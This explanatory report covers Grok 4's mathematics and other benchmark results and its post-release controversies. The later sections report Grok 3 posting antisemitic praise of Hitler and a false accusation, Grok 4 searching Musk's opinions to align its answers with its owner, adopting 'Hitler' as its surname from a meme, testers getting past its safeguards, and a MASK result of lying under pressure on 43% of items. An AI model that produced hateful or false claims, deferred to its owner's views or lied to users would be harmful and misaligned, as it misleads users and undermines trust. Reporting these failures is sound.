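Grok 4 averaged 5 points out of 42, or about 12%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 13.3, o3 got 7 and o4-mini got 6. A human contestant needed 19 for a bronze medal. Many of Grok 4's answers gave only a result, without explanation, which earns few points in a contest that grades proofs.

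xAI's staff then suggested a short prompt that they had used in training, which made the model write longer answers. MathArena ran the test again with this prompt and Grok 4 scored 21%. The other models had not received a prompt tailored to them, so the second score isn't a fair basis for ranking. Epoch AI also noted that all of Grok 4's points were partial credit. No answer earned more than three of the seven points, which in a human contestant would suggest someone who did not really know how to solve the problems.

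MathArena could not test Grok 4 Heavy because xAI did not yet offer it through an API. Choosing the best of 32 answers roughly imitates how Heavy works, so Heavy might not have done much better, but its score is unknown. Six problems are also a small sample. Many mathematicians with PhDs would struggle with olympiad problems after years away from them, so the test doesn't show that the average PhD would have beaten Grok 4.

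But five of the six problems were easy to medium by the contest's standards, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). Unreleased systems from Google and OpenAI solved those five, enough for a gold medal. Musk called that achievement "borderline trivial for AI", and Mowshowitz responded in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* by pointing to Grok 4's score of 11.9%.

Models have since become much better at writing proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later MathArena paper, reports that by May 2026 GPT-5.5 had scored 98% on that year's USAMO and 74% on questions drawn from new research papers. The fault that Naskręcki noticed was more persistent. MathArena's researchers altered statements from recent papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof 72% of the time, and the next-best model only 38%.

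### Tests in other subjects

There is much less outside evidence on subjects other than mathematics. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing professional work. People with doctorates, MBAs or equivalent experience wrote its 80 tasks, which are divided equally among physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Each task resembles a request to a junior colleague for a report of several pages. One task is to explain how an international vaccination fund raised money on the capital markets, and whether other health causes could do the same.

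The person who wrote each task also wrote 15 to 60 criteria for a good answer, then checked responses from Grok 4, o3 and DeepSeek R1 against them. The researchers later used AI judges to score more than 40 models, and the best, GPT-5, scored 65.9%. Leading models had therefore not mastered the tasks Grok 4 was given, but the figure does not show how a physicist or a consultant would have scored on them.

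In computer science, Grok 4 did badly on one test. *CS-54K* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested models on about 4,000 questions from AI research papers, without letting them see the papers. Grok 4 scored 44.7 out of 100, against 71.4 for o3 and 55.8 for GPT-5. It also scored below GPT-4.1 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. Its lowest score, 36.5, was on questions about how the researchers had set up their experiments.

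A researcher who had not read a given paper would also struggle to recall its experimental settings, so the low score does not show that Grok 4 is worse than computer scientists. GPT-4.1 marked the answers. AI judges sometimes favour models from their own company, but GPT-4.1's rankings agreed well with those of human markers. The result mainly shows that Grok 4's lead over its rivals did not extend to every academic subject.

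Grok 4 did better at mathematical programming. Balunovic and colleagues tested six models on 20 recent problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually take a computer program to solve. Grok 4 solved 47.5%, behind GPT-5 at 55% but far ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 12.5%. With so few problems, the gap between Grok 4 and GPT-5 could be due to chance.

Neither ProfBench nor CS-54K covers medicine, law or the humanities, and Artificial Analysis's single combined score cannot fill the gap.

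### Research and Musk's predictions

None of these tests measured the ability to produce new knowledge. The people who set olympiad and FrontierMath problems already know the answers. Epoch AI wrote that it could not assess whether Grok 4 could make interesting conjectures, generalise known results or apply a method from one field to another. It concluded that xAI's large increase in reinforcement learning had not produced a system "capable of doing a mathematician's job".

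Musk thought Grok might discover new technologies by the end of 2025, which has passed. He said he would be "shocked" if it had not done so by the end of the following year, which is almost over. The evaluations above document no invention by Grok 4 or its successors, but they did not test for one, so they can't rule it out.

Other AI systems have begun to contribute to mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that some of the first open problems AI solved came from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to solve long-standing problems. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25% of the mathematics preprints posted in August 2026 acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April. In 6% of the August papers, the mathematicians said that AI had played a substantial part in the research itself.

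These figures cover AI in general, and a theorem proved with OpenAI's model isn't evidence for a prediction about Grok. A discovery by Grok 4.5 would show that Musk was right about where xAI's models were heading, but not that Grok 4 could do research in July 2025. His prediction of new physics has until July 2027 to come true.

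## Failures and controversies after the release

On 8 July 2025, the day before Grok 4's launch, the Grok account on X praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a video-game character. An earlier model, Grok 3, wrote those posts. Soon after the launch, Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions, and it gave its surname as "Hitler".

### The antisemitic posts of 8 July

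Musk announced on 4 July that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Four days later, Grok's account accused a woman in a screenshot of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, and made antisemitic remarks about her supposed surname, Steinberg. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler.

The accusation was also false. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that what seems to be the same video was on TikTok by 2021, four years before the floods. The X account that Grok named appeared to have no connection to the woman. CBS News reported that Grok acknowledged the mistake several times but kept repeating it, sometimes in the same conversation.

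The bot called itself Grok 3 when it retracted one of the posts. A chatbot can be wrong about its own version, but press reports also named Grok 3. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought the update was probably a "soft launch" of Grok 4, according to Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. xAI's later explanation did not involve a new model.

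xAI published that explanation late on 11 July, with an apology. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. A software update on the night of 7 July had accidentally brought back some old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human". In a thread full of hate speech, Grok therefore produced more of it. xAI deleted posts, removed the old code and published the new system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation.

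The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that xAI blamed the instructions, not the underlying model. In a 12 July post that Maginative (2025) reproduced, however, Musk said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The programmer Ian Bicking, quoted on Simon Willison's AI blog, also doubted that the prompt alone explained the behavior, arguing that a small change of prompt does not push other companies' models into Nazism. Both explanations could be partly right, since the instructions may have brought out something the model had learned in training.

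Musk had responded to the posts on the day of the launch, writing on X that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and that xAI was dealing with it. But neither he nor his team mentioned the posts during the livestream, Axios noted. He told viewers that the most important thing was for an AI to be "truth-seeking", TheWrap reported.

### Searches for Musk's opinions

Within two days of the launch, users had noticed that Grok 4 sometimes consulted Musk's views before giving its own. The data scientist Jeremy Howard published an early example. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes reproducing it at the first attempt. He asked Grok 4 whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and told it to answer in one word. The app displays an outline of the model's reasoning, which went like this:

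1. Grok 4 noted that it had no personal opinions, that the question was controversial and that a search might help.
2. It searched the web for Musk's stance on the conflict, then searched X for posts from his account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas.
3. It noted that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", and checked whether his views could guide the answer.
4. It answered "Israel".

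MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that 54 of the 64 sources Grok 4 cited in Howard's test were about Musk's views. Gizmodo counted 29 posts by Musk and 35 web pages, so about 25 of the web pages must have been about his views.

Willison found nothing in the system prompt that told Grok 4 to look for Musk's opinion. The prompt told it to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. His best guess was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it looked for Musk's opinion when a user asked what it thought.

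Two variations fit this explanation. When another user asked the same question, Grok 4 searched for its own past statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked "who should one support" instead of "who do you support", Grok 4 ran five searches, ignored the one-word limit and produced a table of arguments from both sides. Asking the model about itself seems to have prompted the search for Musk's views, but a few trials can't prove this because the same question can produce different answers.

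Journalists found that Grok 4 also searched for Musk's views on other subjects. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes searches for his opinions on abortion and the First Amendment, and on US immigration in a test by TechCrunch. Grok 4 did not search for Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango.

Results also varied between news organisations. CNBC's *Grok 4 appears to seek Elon Musk’s views when answering controversial questions* (2025) reports that Grok 4 backed the Republican Curtis Sliwa for mayor of New York, partly because his focus on crime matched Musk's concerns. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* reports that Grok 4 found no recent posts by Musk about the race, but warned that the Democrat Zohran Mamdani's proposed $30 minimum wage could conflict with "Elon's vision". When AFP asked whether people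 should colonise Mars, Grok 4 gave Musk's opinion as its main answer. But most of AFP's questions produced no reference to him, and CNBC found that many controversial questions did not trigger a search for his views.

xAI's statement of 15 July largely confirmed Willison's guess. The company said that Grok 4 reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the system prompt requiring answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Two days earlier, a note in the prompt had said that a fix to the model itself was in progress. The new line could discourage the searches, but it did not change what the model had learned.

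### The surname

On 13 July the prompt engineer Riley Goodside reported that Grok 4 Heavy, when told to return only its surname, answered "Hitler". TechIssuesToday (2025) reported that several users had got the same answer, and *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* describes the answer as consistent.

xAI explained this in the same statement. Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the web, where it found a viral meme based on the "MechaHitler" posts. It then treated the joke as information about itself. Grok 3's failure had become source material for Grok 4.

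Grok 4 Heavy compares answers from several copies of the model, but the comparison can't catch such a mistake if every copy uses the same search results and misinterprets them in the same way.

According to Willison (2025), xAI instructed Grok 4 not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. xAI later added that this applied "even when asked". These instructions address the surname problem but do not make Grok 4 better at recognising jokes about other subjects.

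### Coding, images and long documents

Grok 4's practical work disappointed some early users. The technology publication Every had expected it to be good at coding but saw signs of overfitting, meaning that training had prepared it too narrowly for benchmark-style questions.

Artificial Analysis's tests were more favourable. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that Grok 4 beat its main rivals on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. It came behind o4-mini on SciCode, which tests scientific programming, and fourth on HumanEval, an older test of writing short functions. These results show that Grok 4 could program well, but they don't resolve Every's complaint, because they also come from benchmarks. Writing a short program from a clear description is also easier than finding a fault in a large one written by others. Musk's team promised a separate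 coding model for August.

Grok 4's ability with images is less disputed, and Musk himself called it a weakness. On an image understanding test run by Roboflow, a computer vision software company, Grok 4 scored 52.2%. GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model released a month later, scored 58.2%. Willison had Grok 4 write code for a picture of a pelican riding a bicycle, then showed it the result. Grok 4 described a "cute, bird-like creature" resembling a duck or a chick, though the drawing may have been as much at fault as the model's ability to interpret it.

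Developers could give Grok 4 up to 256,000 tokens at a time, twice as many as Grok 3 accepted, but the app allowed only 128,000. A model that accepts a long document may still not use all of its text well.

### Safety documentation

Outside testers also got past Grok 4's safeguards soon after its release. Microsoft, which offers the model through its Azure cloud service, found it more likely to produce harmful content than other models the company had evaluated.

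xAI released Grok 4 without a system card or model card. AI companies usually publish one with a major release to describe the model's abilities, its limits and the tests for dangerous behaviour. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who called the lack of a card "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had done them properly.

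Marks worked for a competitor, but xAI had accepted a similar standard at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when it promised to disclose its models' capabilities and be open about their risks. Google and OpenAI had also released models before their safety reports were ready, though most leading companies had published some safety information about their most powerful models. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI and directs the Center for AI Safety, which helped create HLE, said xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

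xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on 20 August, six weeks after the launch, includes some of the better evidence for Musk's claim. To find out whether Grok 4 could help someone make a biological weapon, xAI turned off the model's safeguards, tested its knowledge of laboratory work, and compared its scores with those of human experts.

| Test | Grok 4 through the API | Grok 4 on the web | Human experts |
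|---|---|---|---|
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols (BioLP-Bench) | 47% | 44% | 38.4% |
| Solving problems in virology experiments (VCT) | 60% | 71% | 22.1% |

The virology result is striking because the questions are about practical laboratory problems, which are closer to a specialist's working knowledge than most exam questions. However, xAI used only questions without images and did not say whether the experts had answered the same set. Each test also covers only a small part of biology.

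Grok 4's results in computer security were weaker. According to its model card, outside testers found it worse than a human professional at carrying out a complete cyberattack. Musk could reply that his claim covers only academic questions and that hacking is not one, but the result shows how much the claim depends on that limit.

xAI also tested honesty with MASK, a set of 1,000 questions. The test first puts the model in a situation where lying would be useful, then asks separately what it believes and compares the two answers. Grok 4 contradicted its own stated belief on 43% of the questions, even though xAI had added an instruction to be honest. A model can know the right answer and still fail this test, so the score says little about its knowledge. It matters more to someone who wants to rely on the model as they would on an expert.

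xAI published later safety reports sooner. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November, the day it released that model, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) also carries the release date. xAI revised the Grok 4.6 card five days later and corrected several results, including the one for MASK.

### Whether conduct bears on expertise

Most of these failures did not involve academic questions, which were the subject of Musk's claim. Grok 3 wrote the antisemitic posts, whom to support in a war has no agreed correct answer, and Musk had conceded that Grok 4 might lack common sense. Grok 4 was also fairly hard to mislead on factual questions. When xAI's testers suggested a wrong answer in the question, the model's accuracy changed by only 7% on average.

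Futurism objected that Musk had boasted about Grok 4 while glossing over the racist and antisemitic posts Grok had made that week. This is a fair criticism of the presentation but weak evidence about the new model's academic ability.

The searches for Musk's views are harder to dismiss, because expertise includes judging sources and reasoning independently, especially in subjects where specialists disagree. A political scientist who answered a question about immigration by checking what their employer had posted would not be giving an expert opinion, however well they had done in exams. Musk's claim covers every subject, including political science, history and economics, where much of the work is weighing conflicting evidence.

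Judging sources also matters in some exams. Grok 4 did much better on HLE when it could search the web and run code. But a search for an HLE question about, say, an obscure inscription is unlikely to return many jokes or much propaganda, so success on HLE does not show that the model can judge sources on a contested subject.

Grok 4's response to Willison's reworded question suggests that it could find and set out both sides of an argument, so its failure to do this when he asked for its own view was more a problem of reliability than of knowledge. That counts against Musk's claim if "PhD level" means the judgement of a working specialist, but much less if it means exam performance. The published trials are too few to show how often the problem occurred. xAI also changed the prompt within a week, so the trials are better evidence about the model Musk presented on 9 July than about the one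 people were using by August.
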